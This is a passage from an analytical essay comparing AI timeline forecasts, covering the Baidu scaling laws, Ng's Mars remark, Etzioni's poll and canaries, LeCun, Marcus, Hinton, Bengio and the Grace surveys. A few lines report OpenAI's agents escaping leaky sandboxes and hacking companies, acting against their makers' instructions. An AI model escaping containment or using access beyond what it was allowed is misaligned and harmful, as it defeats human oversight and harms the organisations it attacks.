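His hardware forecast was worse. In 1999 he estimated that the brain performs about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it by about 2020. A $700 graphics card from that year could do about 3 × 10¹³, so he was too optimistic by a factor of several hundred. If he turns out to be right about 2029, it will be partly because AI needed less computing power than he thought, or because companies spent far more than $1,000. He was also among the futurists whose predictions Dan Luu checked in 2022 and found generally wrong, which is a reason not to judge him by his most successful date.

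Kurzweil is only partly an outsider, since he was a director of the Singularity Institute from 2007 to 2010. He discussed the dangers of AI at length in 2005 and admitted that no purely technical safeguard would reliably hold back a hostile superintelligence. But he opposed stopping the research, expected people to merge with their machines, and told readers in a 2014 article not to fear AI. Legg adopted Kurzweil's timeline but did not share his optimism.

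### What Baidu measured

Moravec and Kurzweil knew that computers were getting faster, but they had to guess what the extra speed would do for AI. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017), published by a team at Baidu in December 2017, measured how performance changed with the amount of training data in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. For each task, the team took a leading type of network and split its training data into portions, each about twice the size of the one before. They then searched for the model that did best with each portion and tested it on held-back examples. The experiments used about fifty years of processing time on graphics chips.

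In all four areas, error fell along a power law:

$$\varepsilon(m) = \alpha\, m^{\beta}$$

Here ε is the error, m is the amount of training data, α is a constant for the task, and β is a negative number that sets how quickly the error falls. The exponents imply very different returns from more data:

| Task | β | Fall in error when data doubles | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
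| Images (first guess) | −0.309 | 19% | 9 times |
| Speech | −0.299 | 19% | 10 times |
| Translation | −0.128 | 8% | 225 times |
| Text, by character | −0.094 | 6% | 1,600 times |
| Text, by word | −0.066 | 4% | 39,000 times |

Theorists had mostly expected an exponent of −0.5 or −1, so the returns were smaller than they had predicted, but consistent. Better model designs lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. Two quite different types of word-prediction network had almost exactly the same exponent. The best model size also grew predictably with the amount of data, though more slowly.

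Hestness and colleagues correctly concluded that simply enlarging models and their training data would probably keep improving accuracy, and stressed "the importance of continued computational scaling". But they expected the improvement to level off eventually, and their largest language models did slightly worse than the trend. They blamed poor tuning, and closed much of the gap by adjusting how they trained the models. A sceptic in 2017 could still reasonably have suspected that the improvement was starting to slow.

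The paper treats scaling as an engineering matter. It suggests using the curves to find faults in training, set accuracy targets and plan new computers, and it does not discuss AGI or its dangers. It also does not suggest that better text prediction would produce a model that could write programs or follow instructions. According to its figures, more data helped less in language than in the other areas it tested.

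*A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) cites three groups besides Baidu's that saw power laws between 2015 and 2018, and studies how error depends on data and model size together. It appeared four months before OpenAI's scaling laws. Amodei, who worried about AI, contributed to this line of work through his earlier speech research at Baidu, but measuring how error changes with scale was ordinary machine learning research.

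### Sutton's lesson from history

Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, reached a similar conclusion from the history of AI in his March 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps at first and is satisfying, but progress then stalls, and a simpler method that can use more computing power overtakes those programs. He gave chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as examples. He recommended search and learning because both keep improving as computation gets cheaper.

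GPT-3 appeared fourteen months later and seemed to confirm Sutton's prediction that computation would beat hand-built knowledge. But the essay has no dates or probabilities, and most of it explains successes that had already happened. Sutton himself does not regard language models as a clean example, although most people take them as proof of his prediction. By 2025 he was arguing that they were the wrong route to AGI, because they imitate people instead of learning from the results of their own actions.

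The essay does not discuss danger. Sutton has argued in later talks that people should prepare for AI to succeed them and not resist it, a position close to Moravec's in 1978.

### The forecasts that people forget

Good forecasts are easy to find once the results are in. Armstrong and Sotala used 257 predictions about AI collected by the Singularity Institute, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. They found no sign that expertise helped. The experts' dates were scattered over many decades, and about a third of them (21 of 62) fell between 16 and 25 years after the prediction, as did 13 of the 33 from non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern.

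They also criticized what they called "Moore's law hence AI" arguments, which are based on the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Such an argument works only if AI needs no new insights, and its supporters often did not address that assumption. They cited a 1998 paper by Nick Bostrom as one example, so Bostrom was using Moravec's kind of reasoning long before he wrote *Superintelligence*.

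Nobody seems to have counted how many forecasts of this kind were right. Luke Muehlhauser, who had previously run MIRI, came closest with his study of the history of AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy. The collection of forecasts described in Muehlhauser (2016) has only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three were based on extrapolating computing power to the level of the brain. Most experts had apparently stopped giving dates after the failed forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s. In that period, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected a computer chess champion within ten years, and the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would start an intelligence explosion in 1978.

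Three forecasts are far too few to estimate a success rate, and the wider collection is also biased. People working with MIRI assembled it, and Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the dated forecasts in his version came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of 1990s futurists, or one series of interviews. A search through the machine learning community might have found different people, including some who extrapolated from compute and predicted dates that passed long ago.

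Still, the extrapolators' dates are now close enough to test, whereas a forecaster who always says "twenty years" can never be proved wrong. Kurzweil has kept the same date since 1999, and Moravec's settled near 2030 after slipping badly in the 1970s and 1980s.

### Compute or worry?

The people who trusted the growth of computing differed much more in their attitudes to danger than in their forecasts. Moravec and Sutton welcomed machines replacing people, Kurzweil was hopeful, and Legg thought AI was the century's greatest risk. The Singularity Institute, which worried more than any of them, planned to program a mind by hand. On this evidence, trust in compute explains the good forecasts better than worry about AI does.

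The sample is small, though, and some forecasters who used compute trends still made large mistakes. Moravec relied on them in 1978 and was wrong by at least four decades. In 2001, Yudkowsky combined them with an estimate of what his own design would need. To get a date for AI from a hardware trend, a forecaster also has to guess how much computing is enough, who will pay for it and whether the software will be ready.

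Defenders of the AI risk community can reply that few outsiders acted on the trend. Baidu published its scaling curves in 2017, but OpenAI built GPT-3. Branwen argued in 2020 that Google's laboratories had the money, hardware and people to compete, and lacked only the willingness to act on their beliefs. Nearly five months after GPT-3, he could not name another model of the same standard type with more than 17 billion parameters, about a tenth of GPT-3's size. He suggested that most researchers wanted scale, but not yet.

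This is a good reply, because spending millions of dollars on a forecast shows more confidence than publishing a graph. But it exaggerates how passive outsiders were. Other companies were also following the trend, though less boldly. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) used Baidu's curves to calculate the data and model size needed to reach chosen levels of accuracy on various tasks. Microsoft released its 17-billion-parameter model before GPT-3 came out.

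A few people at OpenAI, rather than the AI risk community as a whole, were bold about scaling. Worry about AI risk may have given Amodei an extra reason to test how far scaling would go. It is harder to say the same of Sutskever, who showed little sign of worrying about AI at the time. He had as much conviction about deep learning as anyone, and thought conviction was what the field lacked.

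## Researchers who dismissed AI risk, and what they said about progress

Moravec and Sutton expected machines to replace people and were not alarmed, so a lack of fear about AI does not imply doubt about its progress. People who say that events have vindicated the AI risk community often overlook this. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that a few hundred people had been "derided as crazy" but "trusted the trendlines" and so correctly predicted AI's recent advances. His claim was only about progress, and he added that it remained to be seen whether they would be right about the next few years. Matthews is less careful, and partly attributes the lack of public warnings from computer scientists in 2015 to their failure to foresee how far deep learning would go.

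Some of those scientists had other reasons for dismissing the risk. In *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), the technologist Ramez Naam quoted Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, as saying that the popular dystopian vision of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy". Etzioni meant that a very intelligent machine need not have any will of its own. He may have been wrong, but his argument doesn't depend on when such a machine arrives.

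### Overpopulation on Mars

The most famous dismissal came from Andrew Ng in February 2015, when he was chief scientist at Baidu, where Amodei was running his speech experiments. In an interview published by Splinter as *The case against killer robots*, Ng compared trying to stop AI from becoming evil to "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars", and said he worked on neither. The comparison became his stock answer. He used it again that December, with Alpha Centauri in place of Mars, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (2015). The following March, Fortune (2016) reported him saying that he didn't object to committees on the subject but didn't want to sit on one.

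Ng's Mars comparison has no date, but elsewhere in the interview he said AI might turn evil in hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, and that he didn't know. He thought human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". He said translation programs had already read more matching English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that people must learn in some other way.

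The observation was correct, and language models still need far more text than a child does, but it was a poor guide to timing. Only two years later, Google researchers introduced the transformer, which they tested mainly on translation. Ng also said it might be hundreds of years before computers could be creative, but by 2022 publicly available programs could generate pictures from written descriptions.

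Whether Ng's main forecast failed depends on what "evil" means. AI has shown no sign of conscious malice yet, but the AI risk community wasn't predicting malice either. If "evil" means acting against its makers' instructions and doing real harm, OpenAI's agents did that about eleven years later. Ng's practical conclusion, that nobody could productively work on the problem yet, held up less well than the forecast. In June 2016, Amodei's *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposed experiments that researchers could run on existing systems.

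Yet Ng expected AI to displace workers in the near future, and much faster than industrialisation had displaced farm labourers. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017), he complained that talk of evil robots distracted people from job losses. Since Todd finds no large effect on employment so far, Ng may have underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve and overestimated how quickly they would affect jobs.

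### Etzioni's poll

In 2016 Etzioni tried to settle the argument with data. That March, on his behalf, the main American society for AI research (AAAI) sent a single anonymous question to 193 of its fellows, an honour for researchers with a long record of important work. The question gave Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows replied, and AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the results:

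| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni called anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon". He added the last two rows together and reported that 92.5% of the fellows put superintelligence beyond that horizon. His headline said that experts did not think superintelligence was a threat to humanity.

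The poll had no question about threats. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, coauthor of the standard AI textbook, made this point in the MIT Technology Review article *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", which counted him among the experts who saw no threat, although he was one of the best-known scientists warning of it. Bostrom would probably have been counted with them too, since he thought surveys of AI researchers put too little probability on late dates. Dafoe and Russell noted that Etzioni could just as well have announced that 75% of experts considered superintelligence inevitable. They also asked whether people should ignore climate change because its worst effects are decades away.

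Etzioni's reply conceded little. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said his poll had offered unique data. The data were unique, but they were about timing. Sceptics were therefore confusing progress with danger years before Matthews did, though they made the opposite mistake of taking long timelines as proof of safety.

The poll's forecast has done well so far. Nobody chose the first ten years, which ended in March 2026 without superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. The next period ends in 2041, and the prediction of the 74 fellows who expected no superintelligence before then looks much less likely to prove right than it did. But the poll recorded only one answer from each person, so someone who gave superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving by 2041 and someone who gave it 1% would both have ticked "more than 25 years".

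### Canaries

Etzioni made a more testable forecast in a February 2020 article. He proposed watching for four "canaries", abilities whose appearance would show that human-level AI was getting closer: programs that frame their own learning problems, cars that drive as well as people, AI doctors, and a voice assistant that can hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic. When he told Amazon's Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large and asked what to do, it couldn't answer. He thought AI was decades away from the versatility of a five-year-old. *Response to Oren Etzioni* (2020), a LessWrong post, reprints the article with a critic's objections.

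The conversation canary had died by November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The driving canary is dead or dying in cities with robotaxis, but robotaxis don't yet drive everywhere people do. No AI does all of a doctor's job. The evidence on whether AI can frame problems is mixed. Claude now leads a good share of Anthropic's research tasks, but agents still do badly at open-ended research, as described below. AI can prove theorems but can't reliably put away toys, so it is hard to say whether it has caught up with the five-year-old.

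Etzioni's "canaries", the warning signs he proposed, were a good idea, and few sceptics said so clearly what would prove them wrong. He applied the same test to Ng's remark about Mars, writing that "until the canaries start dying, he is entirely correct". The canaries started dying some years ago, so by Etzioni's test Ng's remark is no longer entirely correct.

The critic mostly agreed with Etzioni about progress, and thought that AI doctors were far off and that AI probably wouldn't learn to frame its own problems within ten years. They disagreed about what to do in the meantime. Etzioni said there would be "ample time" to design off-switches once a canary died. The critic replied that this work might take many years, and compared waiting for the canaries to refusing to fund disease control until an epidemic had begun.

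### Worried about a distant machine

Luke Muehlhauser held the same combination of views while he was running MIRI. In *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, December 2014), he wrote that he and Bostrom both had "later timelines" for human-level AI than AI scientists tended to have. They wanted research on the danger to start immediately because they thought it would take several decades, not because they expected human-level AI within two decades. He also thought that trends in computing hardware were little help in predicting when human-level AI would arrive, because it depended on unpredictable breakthroughs in algorithms.

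In 2014, the head of the AI risk community's oldest organisation and the writer of its best-known book were both more conservative about when advanced AI would arrive than the mainstream experts they hoped to alarm. This weakens the case for crediting the community with foreseeing rapid progress. Fast progress counted against their forecasts, even though it made their advice more urgent.

Ben Goertzel, who did much to popularise the term AGI, argued in a 2006 talk that people could reach a positive Singularity in ten years "if we really, really try". He later served as the Singularity Institute's director of research, but in 2010 he rejected what he called its "Scary Idea", that AGI would very probably end humanity unless someone first proved the design safe. The ten years passed without a Singularity, but his forecast depended on a serious effort, and he could argue that nobody had made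 one.

The table below compares these researchers. "Soon" means the person thought human-level AI had at least an even chance of arriving within about twenty years.

| | Wanted work on the danger to begin now | Thought the danger remote or manageable |
|---|---|---|
| **Soon** | Shane Legg, 2011: even odds by 2028; AI is the "number 1 risk for this century" | Ray Kurzweil, 2014: human-level AI by 2029; "Don't Fear Artificial Intelligence" |
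| **Later** | Luke Muehlhauser, 2014: "later timelines" than AI scientists. Stuart Russell, 2016: superintelligence in "more than 25 years" | Andrew Ng, 2015: "Maybe hundreds of years from now". Oren Etzioni, 2020: "decades away" from a five-year-old's abilities |

The progress of the past decade favours the top row over the bottom one, but it favours neither column. Comparing only Legg with Ng would suggest that people who worried about AI risk forecast progress better, while comparing only Kurzweil with Muehlhauser would suggest that they forecast it worse.

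Even careful writers have confused the question of AI progress with the question of AI risk. In 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander answered Naam with his own list, *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, which included eminent researchers who had made strong statements about "a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk", so a researcher who expected a Singularity soon and looked forward to it could qualify. The list was good evidence that serious scientists discussed these ideas, but its length is a poor measure of how many were worried.

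### LeCun and Marcus on language models

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, so he is unlikely to underrate neural networks in general. But he doubts that language models will lead to human-level AI, because he thinks text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world.

He made his clearest forecast on the subject in January 2022, when he told Lex Fridman that an object on a table obviously moves if you push the table, but that no text explains this and even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. The forecast failed within about a year, by which time language models were correctly answering that the object would move.

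LeCun gave a more careful version in 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (2024). He estimated that a leading language model's training text came to about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. The optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second. A four-year-old who has been awake for about 16,000 hours has therefore taken in

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2\times10^{7} \approx 10^{15}\ \text{bytes}$$

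or roughly fifty times as much. The arithmetic is right, but it is unclear how much of that flood a mind needs. Children born blind take in none of it through their eyes and still learn to reason. LeCun had better evidence in robotics. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* (2024) includes his remark that AI can't learn to drive in 20 hours like a teenager, or to load a dishwasher after one demonstration like a ten-year-old. That was still broadly true in late 2026. He set no date by which language models would stall, however, so this version can't fail on schedule.

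By October 2026, LeCun was saying that AI mostly replays knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software, according to Park (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24. These exceptions are large, because AI has advanced most in those two fields.

LeCun's view of the danger has not changed. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the escape of OpenAI's agents was "totally preventable", because the agents had done what people asked of them and the company had built leaky sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. This argument is about engineering and would still hold after much more progress in AI. But in Seoul he also said that AI was not clever enough to control humanity and improved too gradually for a dominant system to appear suddenly, which faster progress could refute.

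Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, often appears beside LeCun in lists of sceptics who were wrong. In January 2020 he published a set of simple problems that GPT-2 failed. For example, GPT-2 gave the total as five when told that someone had put two trophies on a table and then added another. Scott Alexander discussed these tests in *My Bet* (2022), arguing that each larger model solves the problems the previous one failed, and that critics then find harder problems and declare that those require true intelligence.

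Marcus did not deny that each model improved on the one before. As Alexander summarises him in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022), he thought the models' ridiculous mistakes showed that they had no working model of the world and would stay deficient until somebody added one. Alexander replied that people may not have a tidy model of the world either. Marcus's claim is almost impossible to score because nobody agreed on what would count as a world model. His March 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" was easier to check, and it looked wrong within about a year, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had both appeared. In his defence, he was criticising deep learning used alone, and the best systems now combine it with conventional software such as calculators and proof checkers.

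Marcus also made testable forecasts. In May 2022 he listed five things AI would not be able to do in 2029, including following the plot of a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and translating mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. He offered to bet $100,000 that AI would not manage three of the five. The forecast is still open, but it looks much riskier than it did in 2022.

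He did not dismiss the danger, though. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, and he argued in an essay titled "AI risk ≠ AGI risk" that widely used, unreliable AI was dangerous however far off AGI might be.

Few sceptics set dates, and the main exception is the roboticist Rodney Brooks. He published a table of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year since without changing the original text. His table is better evidence of how well sceptics forecast than undated remarks, such as the comparison of AI risk to overpopulation on Mars.

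### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

LeCun's two fellow prizewinners provide the strongest evidence that dismissals of risk did depend on timelines. In 2015, The New Yorker reported Hinton telling Bostrom that he expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070. He was already gloomy about it, because he thought governments would use it to terrorise people, but he continued his research. In May 2023 he left Google to speak freely about the danger. He told The New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", but no longer did. His new estimate was 5 to 20 years, without much confidence.

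Bengio changed his view more, writing in August 2023 that he had once thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away but now gave a 90% chance that it would take 5 to 20 years. Both men signed the one-sentence statement of May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" (quoted in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 2025).

Their change of mind counts in favour of the AI risk community. Hinton had believed in neural networks for decades when most of the field did not, yet he still expected human-level AI much later than Legg did. If he underestimated the pace, it is fair to suspect that many researchers who thought the danger too remote to discuss did too. Ng and Etzioni said explicitly that they dismissed the danger because it was far off. People who reasoned this way should now either revise their view of the danger or give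 a new reason for it.

Hinton changed his mind partly because of speed and partly because he had concluded that digital networks have an advantage over brains, since many identical copies can learn different things and then pool what they have learned. The machine learning researcher Michael I. Jordan rejects this account of how superintelligence would arise. "None of the steps in this argument is credible," he told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*. He regards superintelligence as a science-fiction term and attributes the escape of OpenAI's agents to bad engineering.

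LeCun had much the same expertise as Hinton and Bengio and watched the same progress, but did not become worried. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* puts his estimate of the chance of catastrophe at effectively zero, against 99% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Disagreement over timelines could not plausibly explain all of that gap, so the rest must come from their different views of what an advanced AI would do and how well people could control it. A forecasting tournament begun in 2022 likewise found little connection between participants' accuracy about the near future and their beliefs about long-term risk.

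### Fast progress, slow effects

"Progress" can mean improvement in AI's abilities or the change AI brings to society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on 10 November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and call the technology transformative. But they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit how fast it transforms society. Faster drug discovery, for example, still leaves years of clinical trials. Their own two-by-two chart sorts people by how seriously they take AI's potential and how seriously they take such bottlenecks. It puts many heads of AI companies in the same quadrant as some of the industry's fiercest critics, since both expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle.

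Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people should think of AI as something like electricity or the internet, not as a separate species. Their forecast is about AI's effects rather than how fast it improves, so the benchmark results of 2026 do not refute it. Todd's finding of little change so far in economic output supports it.

They are also testing their view of what AI can do. They see a "growing chasm" between open-ended work and tasks whose results a computer can check, where AI has advanced rapidly. In their first trials of whether AI agents could carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's estimate of how much research Claude now leads, although leading tasks under human supervision is easier than producing a good paper alone. They plan to repeat the trials with better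 models, which could show their forecast to be wrong.

Kapoor and colleagues don't dismiss the danger. They want several layers of defence, of which making AI pursue the right goals is only one, and they think the most neglected layer is society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents. The main problem with their position is that bottlenecks may slow the benefits of AI more than the harms. For example, a hospital has to approve a new AI system before it can help patients, but OpenAI's agents didn't need approval from the companies they hacked in July.

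## What surveys of AI researchers predicted

Unlike Ng, Etzioni and LeCun, most AI researchers have never given an interview about the future of their field, so surveys are the best evidence of what they expected. The results depend heavily on who is asked. In Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the median estimate was a 50% chance that machines would reach a high level of intelligence around 2040 to 2050. But only 29 of the 170 respondents came from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors, according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). Another 72 had attended a conference on AGI, and people who go to these are presumably more likely than other researchers to think AGI is coming.

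Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, surveyed a much broader group in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Her team writes to everyone it can reach who has recently published at the field's leading venues. The first two surveys covered NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine learning conferences. In 2023 she added four more venues and wrote to about 20,000 people. AI Impacts has close ties to the AI risk community, so the best record of mainstream opinion was collected by people who were themselves worried about AI risk.

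Grace mainly asks AI researchers when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will be feasible, whether or not anyone achieves it. HLMI exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents assume that no disaster interrupts science. Grace also asks when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than humans. The figures below come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) and *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander's essay comparing the surveys.

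| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Even odds: every task (HLMI) | Even odds: every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

To produce these dates, the team asks each person for three points, such as the years by which HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. It fits a smooth curve to each person's points and averages the curves:

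$$F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i(t)$$

Here F_i(t) is the probability that respondent i gives to HLMI by year t, and the published date is the year in which the average reaches 50%. If half the respondents gave HLMI a 90% chance by 2047 and the other half gave it 10%, the published date would be 2047, although nobody had given even odds for that year. Both fitting the curves and combining them require judgement calls, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

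The 2022 respondents collectively gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2029, and the 2023 respondents gave it a 10% chance by 2027. Its arrival next year would surprise the typical researcher, but researchers as a group had not ruled it out.

The most damaging result for mainstream experts is that the HLMI date moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, even though GPT-3 came out in the middle of that period. It then moved by 13 years in the twelve months that included ChatGPT and GPT-4. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate survey from late 2019, in which respondents gave even odds of human-level AI by 2060. The few who had also answered in 2016 had moved their collective date from 2062 to 2076, though a change of that size in so small a group could be chance. Most of the field seems to have waited for ChatGPT before revising its views, whereas Branwen revised his when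 he saw GPT-3.

### Who answers, and what they say about danger

Most people ignore the invitation, so those who reply might be unusual. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field. Critics have more often suspected that they attract people worried about extinction. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation mentions only the future of AI progress, and that about 95% of those who start the survey finish it. The largest demographic bias she found involved people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates. They were less likely to reply and expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, so the survey's date is probably a little too late.

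In Grace's 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. That estimate stayed the same even though researchers' date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier between 2016 and 2023. In 2023, respondents who had barely thought about the effects of superhuman machines gave the same median as everyone else when asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment. Researchers were less dismissive of the danger than Ng or LeCun. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of the 2023 respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

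The exact figure deserves little weight, because many people who write "5%" may mean only that something is unlikely. In a 2023 experiment reported by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but about 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X".

### Every task or every occupation

Researchers gave a much later date for machines doing every job than for machines doing every task better than people. The gap was 77 years in the 2016 survey, 104 years in 2022 and 69 years in 2023. The date for jobs should be about the same as the date for tasks, or earlier, because jobs are made of tasks and a machine that could do every task better than people could presumably do every job.

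Grace and colleagues do not know why researchers gave later dates for occupations than for tasks. Respondents are told to assume that science continues undisturbed only in the question about tasks. They answer the question about occupations after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after being asked to name a job that machines will take over last. Thinking about particular jobs may make them more cautious. They may also associate the word "occupation" with physical work, or picture employers replacing their staff, despite the instruction to consider only what is feasible.

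The jobs people named were most often in computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, compared with 77 for science and 56 for healthcare. Three years later, these are among the fields where AI has advanced fastest.

Grace also got very different forecasts when she asked some respondents for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving, and others for the probability that it would arrive within a fixed number of years. In 2023, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 34. She gives the two versions equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate.

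Anyone comparing mainstream experts with the AI risk community can therefore choose from a wide range of dates. Legg's date for even odds, 2028, is 33 years earlier than the 2016 survey's date for tasks and 110 years earlier than its date for occupations, though the same researchers supplied both survey dates. Alexander suggests that many of them had never considered the question and made up an answer on the spot. That seems likely, and if so, the surveys are better evidence that most researchers had no firm view about AGI than that the field expected it in 2061.

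### Nine expected, ten achieved

Researchers may be better at predicting things closer to their own work. In 2016 Grace also asked them about 32 narrower milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. Patrick Levermore, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, scored their answers in March 2023 in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*.

Grace had defined a milestone as feasible if a leading laboratory could reach it within a year of deciding to try. Levermore therefore allowed an extra year, comparing what AI had publicly done by February 2023, six and a half years after the survey, with what the median researcher had thought would be feasible after five and a half. He estimated that the researchers had expected about nine of the 32 milestones. He judged that ten had happened, with a 90% range of 7 to 15 because some were hard to judge.

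Levermore's post exists in two versions, one with a Brier score of 0.19 and the other with 0.21. Both are dated 1 March 2023 and neither mentions a revision, so it is unclear which came later. Applying his scoring rule to his published table of forecasts and outcomes gives 0.21, so that is the safer figure.

He then tested whether the researchers had generally predicted milestones too late or too early. If their dates had been consistently too late, moving them all earlier would have improved the score. Dividing every waiting time by 1.5 instead worsened it to 0.29, and multiplying by 1.5 worsened it to 0.27. Two milestones show why. Researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would answer simple factual questions better than an expert within five years, and it did. Multiplying the waiting times by 1.5 lowers that probability to 10% and raises the squared error from 0.25 to 0.81. They also gave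 a 50% chance that AI would beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds within four years, and a 90% chance within six, but it did not. Dividing the waiting times by 1.5 raises the four-year probability to 90%, and the error again rises from 0.25 to 0.81.

Levermore's method exaggerates the size of this effect. He rounded each probability down to the nearest one the researchers had stated. Six milestones that happened had a 10% chance by his cutoff and a 50% chance at ten years. Dividing ten by 1.5 gives 6.7 years, which is still past the cutoff, so the faster forecasts scored no better on these six. Drawing straight lines between the stated probabilities instead of rounding gives scores of about 0.22 for the real forecasts, 0.23 for the slower ones and 0.25 for the faster ones, so the real forecasts are still the best, but only narrowly.

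Mainstream experts were therefore not badly wrong in 2016 about the overall pace of the next few years, which is strong evidence against the claim that the field saw nothing coming. It is weaker evidence of expertise than it looks, though, because the researchers knew little about which milestones would be met. Someone who expected nine successes but had no idea which, and so gave every milestone a 28% chance, would have scored 0.22.

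The researchers were too optimistic about games and robots and too pessimistic about language, a pattern that Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper also noted in a 2023 article for Planned Obsolescence. Four milestones were missed despite having at least even odds: Angry Birds, StarCraft, learning Atari games from twenty minutes of play, and folding laundry. Most of the six surprises involved language or code, including transcribing speech, writing simple Python programs and answering questions that have no definite answer. The two errors cancelled out, but the researchers had underestimated the most important area, since language models became the main route to general-purpose AI.

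### The same questions in 2022

Alexander was also impressed by the 2016 answers. He judged that six milestones had come earlier than the dates by which the researchers had given them a 50% chance, and six had come later. He then looked at the 2022 survey, which repeated the questions.

By early 2023, AI had reached nine of the milestones on his 2022 list, all before the dates by which the 2022 respondents gave them a 50% chance. For eight of the nine, the respondents had thought there was less than a 10% chance of AI reaching the milestone so soon. Some had happened before the survey began. For example, an AI beat a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected AI to be good enough to win that tournament in 2027.

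Respondents might have assumed that nobody would ask about things AI could already do, and so read the questions as asking for something harder. ChatGPT provides a fairer test, because it came out about three months after the survey closed. Alexander reports that the judges credited it with five new milestones:

- sorting lists much longer than any it had trained on
- answering simple factual questions better than an expert
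- answering open-ended factual questions better than an expert
- giving good answers to questions with no definite answer
- explaining an AI's moves in a computer game

The researchers had expected these tasks to take between four and ten years. It may be generous to credit ChatGPT with them, since in its first months it often invented facts, unlike an expert with a search engine. But soon afterwards GPT-4 could do most of them, even by a strict standard.

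Alexander thinks the field did so well in 2016 and so badly in 2022 because people choose a waiting time that sounds right for a problem of a given difficulty, and choose much the same one whenever somebody asks. Between the surveys, the researchers' predicted dates slipped by a median of three years. The dates would have slipped six years if the researchers had been doing only this, and not at all if they had kept to their original forecasts. In 2016, for example, they expected AI to write a good high school history essay in 2023, which Alexander counts as exactly right, and in 2022 they expected it in 2025.

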